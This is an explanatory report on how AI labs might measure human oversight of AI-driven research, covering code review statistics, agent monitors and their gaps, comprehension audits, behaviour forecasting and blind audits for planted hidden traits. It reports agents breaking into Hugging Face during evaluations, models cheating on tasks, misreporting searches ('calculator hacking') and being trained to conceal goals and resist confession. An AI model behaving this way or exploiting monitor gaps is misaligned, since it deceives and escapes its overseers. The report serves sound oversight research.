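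Part of the decline comes from code changes getting longer. The average reviewed change, calculated by dividing the study's line counts by its counts of reviewed changes, was about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026 it was about 600 lines without detected AI (65% longer) and 770 with it (110% longer). Comments per reviewed change fell much less, by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups.

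People may leave fewer comments per line without paying less attention. The line counts include automatically generated files, which people don't normally read line by line. Automated reviewers may also point out small mistakes before a person reviews the change, leaving less to comment on. But the study counts any comment from a person's account as human, even if a model drafted it, so human attention could have fallen further than the comment counts suggest.

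### How weighting changes the review rate

AI-assisted changes were reviewed less often than other changes, with a median monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points. These rates pool all changes, so a project that merges thousands has far more influence than one that merges a few dozen. Bodkin and colleagues therefore calculated an average across projects, weighting each by its number of core contributors so that every contributor counted equally. The gap then nearly disappeared. In June 2026, the review rate was 78.1% for changes with detected AI and 78.2% for those without.

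For example, suppose two projects have ten core contributors each. One merges 100 AI-assisted changes and reviews 90% of them, while the other merges 300 and reviews 60%. The pooled review rate is 67.5% (270 out of 400), but the rate weighted by contributors is 75%. The pooled rate describes the typical change, while the weighted rate describes the typical contributor's project.

The weighted result for the gap between AI-assisted and other changes is evidence that reviewers don't generally neglect a change because AI helped write it. The low pooled rate probably comes from a few busy projects that review less. But a mistake in unreviewed code can do harm wherever the code came from, so a lab needs the pooled rate to know how much unread code it has accepted.

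Bulk accounts produced 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The review rate for all three groups combined fell from about 76% to 68%, although the largest group's rate barely changed. The number of merged changes that no other person had reviewed rose from about 4,000 a month to 16,000, and bulk accounts produced nearly two fifths of the 16,000.

The fall in the bulk accounts' own review rate is less certain. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, these accounts' rate was 44% in June 2026, close to its level in early 2024. Much of the drop to 20% therefore comes from new projects joining the data. There are only 42 bulk accounts, so one new project with its own procedures can change the figure considerably.

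### Three times the code, the same amount of comment

Comments per line could also fall because reviewers have the same amount of attention to spread over more code. The study followed 337 regular contributors, 202 of whom had detectable AI use. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code that these AI users submitted grew by 202%, to 3.02 times the old volume. If comments per line fell to 36% of the old rate, the total number of comments was

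3.02 × 0.36 ≈ 1.09

times the old level. Attention, as far as comments measure it, held steady while the work tripled. The same calculation for contributors without detected AI gives 2.32 × 0.46, or about 1.07.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it multiplies a median for individual contributors by a rate pooled over all changes. The growth figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.47 to 4.36, which would put total comments between 0.9 and 1.6 times the old level.

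A calculation that uses only pooled data avoids the mixture. Reviewers, excluding bulk accounts, left about 18,000 comments a month in early 2024 and 37,000 in June 2026, while the amount of reviewed code rose almost fivefold. Comments doubled in this calculation because the later data include more projects and people. In both calculations, reviewing grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

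A lab's remedy depends on whether the total number of review comments has fallen or only the rate. If reviewers are writing as many comments as before, telling them to try harder may achieve little. The lab would need more reviewers, less code, or tools that help each reviewer understand more.

### From public projects to private labs

The study is weak evidence about how closely people check code inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Public projects may accept work from strangers, while colleagues at a lab can discuss a change in meetings or chats that never enter the review record. Labs can also require review in a way that volunteers can't. But Anthropic reports that its code volume has grown far more than these contributors' did. If reviewers' capacity has grown as slowly at Anthropic as in public projects, comments per line may have fallen much further there.

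Open-source contributors also have reasons to hide their use of AI. A lab that repeated the study on its own records could use its transcripts to separate AI-written code from human-written code almost completely. It should include bulk accounts and automated agents, since excluding them would remove much of the code that nobody reads.

### Anthropic's monitoring of its agents

Much of what agents do never becomes a code change. They run commands, search files, start experiments and, as Wheatley notes, pass dozens of tasks to other agents. People could not read all of this, so labs use AI monitors to examine it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) name three ways to oversee agents: monitoring them in real time, auditing their work afterwards, and steering them as they work. Anthropic's September disclosure, which estimated Claude's share of its research, also gave figures for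 real-time monitoring and auditing.

One monitor checks an agent's action before it happens and can block or modify it. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 in total. A second monitor analyses completed work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and people examine the 50 or so with the highest priority.

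Human reviewers therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If each takes half an hour to read, 50 transcripts take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working 40 hours a week, so some selection is unavoidable, but Anthropic could review ten times as many transcripts with about six full-time reviewers.

IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's systems flag 0.1% to 0.2% of agent activity for review. If the flagged activity is the same 100,000 transcripts, the monitor examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and people read one in every one to two million. The report doesn't give the unit of activity, so this is only a possible reading.

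A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad actions. To find out which, a lab has to plant actions it knows are dangerous and count how many the monitor catches.

### Coverage, delay and escalation

**Coverage** is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines. A lab that calculates it from the monitor's own log will always get 100%, because activity that bypasses the monitor never enters that log. The total amount of agent activity has to come from a separate record, such as the log of computing jobs.

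A lab might monitor 98% of its agents' activity and leave out only its hacking tests, where agents are most likely to attack something. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research centre GovAI therefore recommends separate coverage figures for different kinds of deployment. OpenAI was not running monitors that read its agents' written reasoning during the evaluations in which those agents broke into Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), such monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

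Gaps in monitoring can also last a long time. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers were inactive for these chats over 11 months. These classifiers don't supervise research agents, but for monitors that do, a lab should likewise test regularly that each one is running and report how long any gap lasted.

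**Delay** is the time between an action and its detection. A lab should measure separately how long the monitor takes to flag the action, how long it takes for a person to see the flag, and how long that person takes to respond. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions in a day, so a person who sees a flag the next morning may be too late to prevent the damage. The slowest cases matter more than the median, which can hide them. If people see 95 of 100 flags within a minute and the other five after a week, the median delay is still under a minute.

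**Escalation rate** is the share of flagged activity that goes to people. For Anthropic's second monitor, it is about 0.05%. A higher rate isn't always better. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* notes that cybersecurity analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. But when the rate is very low, which serious cases people see depends on how the flagged activity is ranked. Even with a perfect ranking, if 200 of a week's 100,000 flagged transcripts contained something serious, a team that read 50 would miss at least 150 of them.

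GovAI recommends testing this process with synthetic attacks and reporting how many reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. Suppose a lab plants 200 attacks. The monitor flags 180, but only 20 rank high enough for human review, and the reviewers recognise 15. The lab could truthfully report that its monitor caught 90% of the attacks, although reviewers recognised only 7.5%.

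OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flag. GovAI objects that this shows little about the monitor if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Testing with planted attacks avoids this problem, as long as some of the attacks are subtle.

Even if an accurate monitor covered all the work, people might still not understand it. A monitor that looks for dangerous actions isn't designed to flag an agent that mistakenly runs an experiment on the wrong dataset and reports the result. Checking for such errors may improve the results, but if staff still can't explain them, they lack oversight as Chan and colleagues define it.

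The same coverage may become less useful over time. Monitoring depends on being able to inspect agents' actions and reasoning, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models and found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Coverage figures should therefore always appear with a recent catch rate for planted attacks.

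### Defects in work that people checked closely or lightly

Comments and escalations measure checking while it happens. Chan and colleagues propose a retrospective defect count to assess whether the checking worked. For each level of checking, by people or by automated systems, a lab calculates the share of AI-produced work that later turned out to be faulty. It also records how serious each fault was and how long it took to find.

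The lab first chooses a group of AI-produced changes or experiments and records how each was checked: not at all, by an automated reviewer, by a person who only approved it, or by a person who examined it in detail. It then follows each one for the same period, perhaps six months, and counts the faults found. Without a fixed period, a lab whose output is growing quickly would appear to improve, because most of its code would be too new for anyone to have found the faults.

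The main difficulty is that sensible managers assign riskier work to closer review. In this invented example, close checking halves the rate of faults in both risky and routine changes:

| | Closely checked | Later found faulty | Lightly checked | Later found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 180 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Routine changes | 100 | 2 (2%) | 700 | 28 (4%) |
| All changes | 280 | 20 (7.1%) | 720 | 32 (4.4%) |

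In the bottom row, close checking looks harmful because most of the closely checked changes were risky to begin with. A manager who read only that row might cut back on the reviews that were working best.

Comparing changes of similar risk solves the problem in this table, but real risk categories are rough, and reviewers may spot dangers that the categories leave out. Random assignment is more reliable. The lab could give every risky change a close review as usual and choose at random which routine changes also get one. It would need about 1,100 routine changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 4% and 2% fault rates above. A lab whose agents produce thousands of changes a week could collect that many quickly, though it would still have to wait for the faults to appear.

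Lightly checked work can also have a low recorded fault rate because nobody has gone back to look for faults. A mistake in an old experiment may stay hidden for years, whereas many people notice when code that everyone uses fails. A lab can correct for this by re-examining a random sample from each group with equal care. If this finds faults in 6% of lightly checked changes, but only 4% had recorded faults, a third of the faults had gone unnoticed.

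## Testing whether staff understand what they have built

A lab might find few faults in its AI-written code even if nobody on its staff can explain it. The direct way to find out is to question the people responsible for the work without letting them use AI to answer. Such a test is worth running only if people can produce good work with AI without understanding it, and several experiments suggest they can.

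### Producing work without understanding it

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

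The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives averages of 50% and 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Anyone judging by finished work alone would have rated the AI group higher, because all of its members completed both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

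The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise an AI's code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, and fixing those errors probably taught them how the library behaves.

How people used the assistant seems to matter too. Four developers who had it write everything and pasted in the result averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who also had it write the code, but then asked questions about it, averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been the ones who asked questions. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern in two problem-solving studies and could not establish the cause either.

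Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used an AI assistant for mathematics problems did worse and gave up more readily once the researchers took it away. A further experiment, with 201 people, had results in the same direction for reading comprehension. But in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had AI help while reading code understood it about as well as people who did not. Most scores were close to the maximum, so the questions may have been too easy to show a difference.

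None of these experiments took place inside an AI lab. Shen and Tamkin tested people on an unfamiliar library right after a short task, whereas a lab's researchers may work on the same system for years. Experience may not protect those researchers from learning less when they use AI. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people using agents no longer have to think through their questions, but they did not test this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale at which people now use AI.

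The early trials also suggest that staff who are tested without AI may use it anyway. In the first trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. Shen and Tamkin then gave stricter instructions, but about 25% still did. They solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens.

### A minimum level of understanding

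Anthropic found the same worry among its own engineers and calls it the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. Some of the engineers occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents itself weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

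If understanding can fade while output stays good, a lab needs to decide how much of it staff must keep. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person who falls below it can still approve an AI's work but can no longer tell whether the work deserves approval. Staying above it takes three abilities, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another:

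- verification, which means finding unsupported steps and contradictions in work that reads well;
- reconstruction, which means rebuilding the reasoning behind the work, under time pressure and without an AI summary;
- boundary awareness, which means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high to go on.

To meet this standard, a software engineer has to know what a program assumes, which conditions must always hold, how the program can fail and why its designers made the choices they did, but doesn't have to remember syntax. Lin and colleagues suggest several checks that the engineer would do without AI, such as walking through the code, tracing the causes of a past incident or diagnosing a planted bug. A tester might alter a copy of the program that loads training data so that it silently skips every hundredth file, then give the engineer an hour to find the fault. An engineer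 who can only hand the bug back to the AI is probably below the threshold.

The checks exclude AI because they test whether a person can still reason when the AI is unavailable or its answer is in dispute. Staff can still use AI in their daily work. If staff fail a check, Lin and colleagues propose that the organisation change how people work with the AI, add a second reviewer or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it. They argue that no one should have to answer for work they have no real means of checking.

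Lin and colleagues do not say what score is enough and leave each field to define its own minimum. They argue that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding drops too low, but they have no measurements to support this. If oversight declines gradually instead, any pass mark is partly a matter of choice. For AI labs, the most detailed attempt to define a minimum is the comprehension audit.

### How a comprehension audit works

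In a comprehension audit, examiners question the people responsible for a piece of research, and the lab has to stop relying on the work if nobody can explain it. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional cases, which they wrote with Claude's help. In one, a team of five has built a program that tries many training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code.

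The auditors begin by choosing a contribution, a unit of work that someone is accountable for and that changes the lab's products or beliefs. It might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and it can include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, including what agents did. Auditors can choose at random or look for work that is important, new or poorly reviewed. They pick the fictional team because its output has tripled while reviewers' comments per line have fallen.

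Next, the auditors study the code, design documents, results and records of decisions, without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about the work, but they have to know it well enough to run the examination themselves. If the team clearly understands its work, or the risk is low, the auditors can stop here and write a short report giving their reasons. But they still have to examine any contribution they drew at random, because dropping the ones that look fine would distort the sample.

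The team learns of the audit only when the auditors are ready to meet. Its managers propose who will attend, and the auditors can add anyone who did a material part of the work. The meeting must happen before people have time to learn what they didn't know, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days that allows. If the team misses the deadline, the auditors record "Unable to Assess", and the lab must treat the contribution as if it had failed until the meeting happens.

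The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Staff explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must say when an answer draws on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors are judging what the team knew at the time.

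Follow-up questions matter more than the opening ones. The fictional team's leader describes the program well and defends its scoring method. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader answers that the program would leave it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that it replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore rank above a finished one, and nobody in the room knows whether this has already happened.

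How much staff have to know depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | For every question, at least one person can answer it properly |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | For every question, at least one person has given it due thought |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole knows |

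The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They give a conditional pass for gaps in less critical parts or gaps left by someone who has quit. They fail a team for a single critical gap or a pattern of smaller gaps in an important area. The fictional team fails, even though it explained the design well, its automated tests passed and colleagues had reviewed every code change.

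The other fictional case ends in a pass. An engineer saw a benchmark score swing by six points, reran the test under different conditions, got a normal result and reported that one. The engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, can't justify leaving out the first run and never filed the problem in the bug tracker. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as poor scientific judgement rather than a failure of understanding, because the engineer knows what was done and sees the weakness when questioned. Separating the two gives staff less reason to hide mistakes. But another examiner could fairly conclude that someone who can't justify excluding a result doesn't understand the analysis, and a pass doesn't guarantee that the reported result is right.

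After a conditional pass, the responsible manager must close the gap by a deadline. After a failure, the lab pauses the release and internal use of every system that depends on the contribution, and an executive takes responsibility for the repair. The fictional team must find out whether a broken run ever won, correct the scoring and show the auditors that it now understands the program. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. When an expert on an important system leaves, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining staff two months to rebuild the knowledge if they want to keep extending the system.

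The team can correct a draft of the report and appeal the final version to a review board. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a second examination would give the team more time to study.

No lab has piloted the procedure. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial with at least 22 audits and no binding pauses, in which two auditors would grade separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. If failing grades are rare, auditors could meet that target by chance. Two auditors who each failed 5% of cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time. A pilot should therefore also report how often the auditors agree about the gaps that at least one of them found.

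### Why staff don't have to explain the model's internals

Auditors ask staff least about the model itself, because nobody could answer. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research describes making a model as "sort of growing it". If auditors required staff to explain why a model gave a certain answer, every team would fail, and the grades would not show which teams had lost track of their work.

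Staff can still explain which data they chose, what the training code does with it, which tests they ran and how they interpreted the results. Human researchers could always answer such questions about their own work, so asking them shows whether the lab has lost some of that understanding through automation. The drawback of excluding questions the field can't yet answer is that a lab could pass every audit and be unable to explain why its model deceives people. The standard depends on what the field knows, so it should rise as interpretability research adds to that knowledge.

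### How many audits a lab needs

Suppose a fraction f of a lab's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability p, the lab needs

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

audits, rounded up. If a quarter of contributions would fail and the lab wants a 99% chance of finding a failure, the formula gives 16.01, so it needs 17 audits.

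| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 contributions a modest number for one quarter. That is enough to raise an alarm about a widespread loss of understanding, but far too few to measure how widespread it is. If four of the 17 fail, the estimated failure rate is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 47%, so staff might not understand about a tenth of the lab's work, or nearly half of it.

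Even if all 17 contributions pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 16% (the value of f for which (1 − f)¹⁷ = 0.05), so almost one contribution in six could still be work that nobody can properly explain. The lab would need 59 passes in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

Tracking a trend takes even more audits. To estimate a failure rate of about 25% to within five percentage points, a lab needs about 290. In the proposed pilot, a pair of auditors completes two a week, so 290 would take them nearly three years. A rise from two failures in one quarter to four in the next should prompt questions, but it isn't evidence that understanding has declined.

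These figures hold only for contributions that the auditors chose at random. Suppose they find that one of ten random contributions fails, as do five of ten chosen for their warning signs. The estimated failure rate for the whole lab is 10%, not the 30% from combining the two groups. The targeted audits are still worth doing because they find more problems per audit, but the lab has to report them separately, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend.

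The formula also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but failures probably cluster in certain teams. If a lab has ten teams that produce equal amounts of work, and one of them understands none of its own, seventeen audits drawn at random from the whole lab have an 83% chance of including that team. Auditing two contributions from each team takes three more audits and is certain to include it.

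### Cramming, competence, blame and delay

Staff can beat an audit by studying for it. Short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions can expose a rehearsed answer. Auditors can also compare what people tell them with records from the time of the work. Cramming makes the audit weaker evidence about the work that nobody examined, although someone who learns the code the night before the meeting does then know it. If a quarter of contributions would fail and half of those teams crammed successfully, the apparent failure rate would be 12.5%, and the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure would drop from 99% to 90%. Secret use of AI would have the same effect, and Shen and Tamkin's early trials suggest that a rule against it needs enforcing. Holding the meeting in person would help.

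Incompetent examiners would also miss failures. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have the technical knowledge of subject experts, long engagements and access to the lab's code and training materials. Few organisations can supply such people, and most of those that can depend on labs for access, which puts their independence in doubt. In the pilot, auditors would have about two weeks to learn how the lab works. That may be enough to ask how a program is organised, but finding the question about broken runs takes a much closer reading. Auditors who rely on AI for that reading risk not understanding the work themselves, which is the problem they are testing for, so the review board is supposed to watch for this.

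Staff may fear that the audit will make them scapegoats for a company that rushed them. Bodkin and colleagues say that the whole team shares responsibility for understanding, that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review, and that managers and executives have to arrange to fix it. These protections are sensible but hard to enforce, since everyone in the meeting will remember who couldn't answer. They may also weaken one of the audit's expected benefits by making people feel less accountable. Bodkin and colleagues cite Mosier and colleagues (1996), who found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. A lab has to make teams feel accountable without making individuals afraid, and only a trial can show whether it can do both.

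The audits themselves would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues expect 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting onboarding and setting up access. Delays could be a much greater burden. A failure in code that every training run uses might hold up all of a lab's releases, and a company racing others would be tempted to soften the grades. Bodkin and colleagues think the best remedy is an outside mandate that binds all the competitors. Their pilot would not measure the burden of delays, because it leaves out the binding pauses. Some delay is deliberate, however, since the audit is meant to stop a lab from building on work that its staff don't understand.

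### Whether AI review could make human understanding unnecessary

All of this effort would be pointless if people didn't need to understand the work. An AI reviewer can read every line of code at any hour, which overstretched human reviewers can't. It also wouldn't need to be very good to outperform people, who missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. If AI reviewers became clearly better than experts at finding faults, requiring people to understand the work could slow a lab down without making it safer.

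People have given up this kind of understanding before. Like Chan and colleagues, some of Anthropic's engineers compare AI coding with high-level programming languages, which left most programmers without deep knowledge of how a computer manages its memory. One engineer admitted to losing skills but expected to be able to recover them if necessary. Another doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person has followed, and people need to understand only the statement it proves.

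Some researchers already work this way or want to. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the company's Astra model produces. They also cite a plan by Lu and colleagues (2026) to automate AI research from end to end without human inspection, and the startup Recursive, which relies on automated review.

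Lin and colleagues reply that better AI makes the danger harder to see. When errors are rare, people get little practice at finding them and are least prepared for the unusual case that matters most. This argument is good as long as people will have to step in when something goes wrong, but it is weaker against someone who expects another AI to handle the unusual cases too.

Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that making such automation safe is an unsolved research problem, as does Recursive. Bodkin and colleagues would keep human understanding as a requirement until a developer can present a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. To support this, they cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that calls for explicit human approval before any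 AI system improves itself, though they would not accept approval without understanding.

This puts the burden of proof on those who would remove people from the process. That seems right for now, because a flaw in a trained model is hard to remove and may never be noticed. The comparison with programming languages and proof checkers is also imperfect. A compiler translates by fixed rules and a proof checker has an exact statement to check against, but research code rarely comes with a full description of what it should do. An AI reviewer might well have noticed that the fictional team's program filled in missing scores, but it would have recognised this as a fault only if it knew that the team meant to exclude broken runs.

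But the answer describes only the current evidence, which doesn't rule out AI review becoming good enough. Comprehension audits must meet the same standard, and nobody has shown that teams who pass them let fewer faults through.

A lab could test both claims by planting faults in a large set of contributions, then counting how many an AI reviewer finds alone and how many of the rest are found by people who have passed an audit of the same work. Suppose the AI finds 990 of 1,000 faults. If people find five of the remaining ten, their understanding helps them catch faults the AI misses, and the AI may have missed some of those five for the same reason the model that wrote the code made them. If people find none of the ten, and the result holds for subtle faults and deliberate sabotage, the lab would have much less reason to require that people understand every important contribution. Some staff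 would still have to understand the AI reviewer and the test, or the lab would have no reason to trust the result.

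## Testing whether a lab can predict and explain its models' behaviour

Comprehension audits include few questions about the trained model itself, because nobody can yet explain one fully. Staff can still know a lot about a model, and a lab can test this by asking them to predict its behaviour or to find a trait that colleagues have secretly trained into it. The lab can also calculate how much of the model's internal activity its interpretability tools reproduce, and count the behaviours that surprised everyone.

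### Forecasts made before a test

People who understand a model should be able to predict roughly how it will do on a test nobody has run yet. To check this, someone outside the team writes questions with clear answers, such as whether the new model will cheat on more than 5% of a set of coding tasks. Each staff member gives a probability and a reason, without running the model or asking an AI. The lab stores their responses where nobody can change them, runs the test and scores the forecasts.

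A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Suppose a researcher gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.04. Their average is 0.23, and nearly all of it comes from the 0.8 given to an event that didn't happen. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the researcher barely did better than someone who knew nothing.

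Someone who knew that such events happen about a third of the time, and gave that probability for every question, would have scored 0.22 and beaten the researcher. A lab should compare its staff's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the last one. Otherwise, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy.

Three forecasts are also far too few. Suppose a team is 80% sure of each answer and is right 80% of the time. Its long-run Brier score is 0.16, but on 20 questions it has about a 9% chance of scoring 0.25 or worse through bad luck. On 100 questions, that chance is below 0.1%. The questions should cover different kinds of behaviour, because ten forecasts about the same kind of cheating could all be wrong at once.

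The lab should read the reasons researchers give for their predictions as well as the scores. A researcher might correctly predict that a model will cheat less, but attribute this to a change in training when the new tasks simply offered fewer chances to cheat.

### Forecasting misbehaviour after release

A lab can also forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method for this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it found became the forecasts. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from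 four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

In the strictest trial, which used GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

Across the forecast releases, when a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

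Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat a no-change baseline in only 11 of 20 categories and were no better than it overall. They beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A lab that scores itself on every category will therefore get much of its credit for behaviours that stayed the same, so it should report a separate score for those that changed.

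The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

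Someone who knew nothing about how GPT-5.4 works could have carried out this procedure. It is valuable for showing whether the lab's tests resemble real use, but it doesn't show whether staff understand the model. A lab can measure both by collecting forecasts twice, once before anyone runs the model and again after the simulation. If only the second set is accurate, the lab has good tests, but its staff don't understand the model very well.

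Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to spot a large error in a lab's figures, but not a small one.

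Both versions, like any test of limited size, will probably miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulation as one method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to bring out bad behaviour.

### Searching for a planted trait

In a blind audit, one team trains an unwanted trait into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the right answer, which they wouldn't with an ordinary model, so they can calculate how often the other teams find it.

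*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an early exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025). The organisers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the automated judge that scored its answers, and not to reveal this aim. Three of the four investigating teams found the hidden aim, relying heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. A lab's own staff can search that data, but outside auditors often can't, so they might not find a trait that the lab's staff found.

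Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and trained each into four versions of the same open model. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. They then trained both models in each pair not to confess, one more heavily than the other.

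The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. It submitted ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had | Attempts that succeeded |
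|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and records of standard automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and replies whose opening words a second AI had written | 51.6% |
| Chat and messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat and the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a second AI to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no more often than with chat alone. The variety of the prompts seems to have mattered more than the techniques.

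The averages combine very different results for different models. With the best tool, the investigator found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that learned from documents and had lighter training against confessing. For models that learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the best tools were little better than chat. A lab could greatly raise its detection rate by planting behaviours in a way that makes them easier to find, so it should report how it planted them.

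Using a different method can help more than repeating the same one. With chat alone, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With records of standard tests, it succeeded less often overall and found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, but it found the tendency to defer in 41.

A detection rate also shows how much reassurance a lab can take from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose one in ten of a lab's models has a hidden trait, and its auditors find such traits 58% of the time. If they find nothing in a model, the chance that it has a hidden trait falls from 10% to about 4.5%. At the 35.5% detection rate for chat alone, it would fall only to 6.7%.

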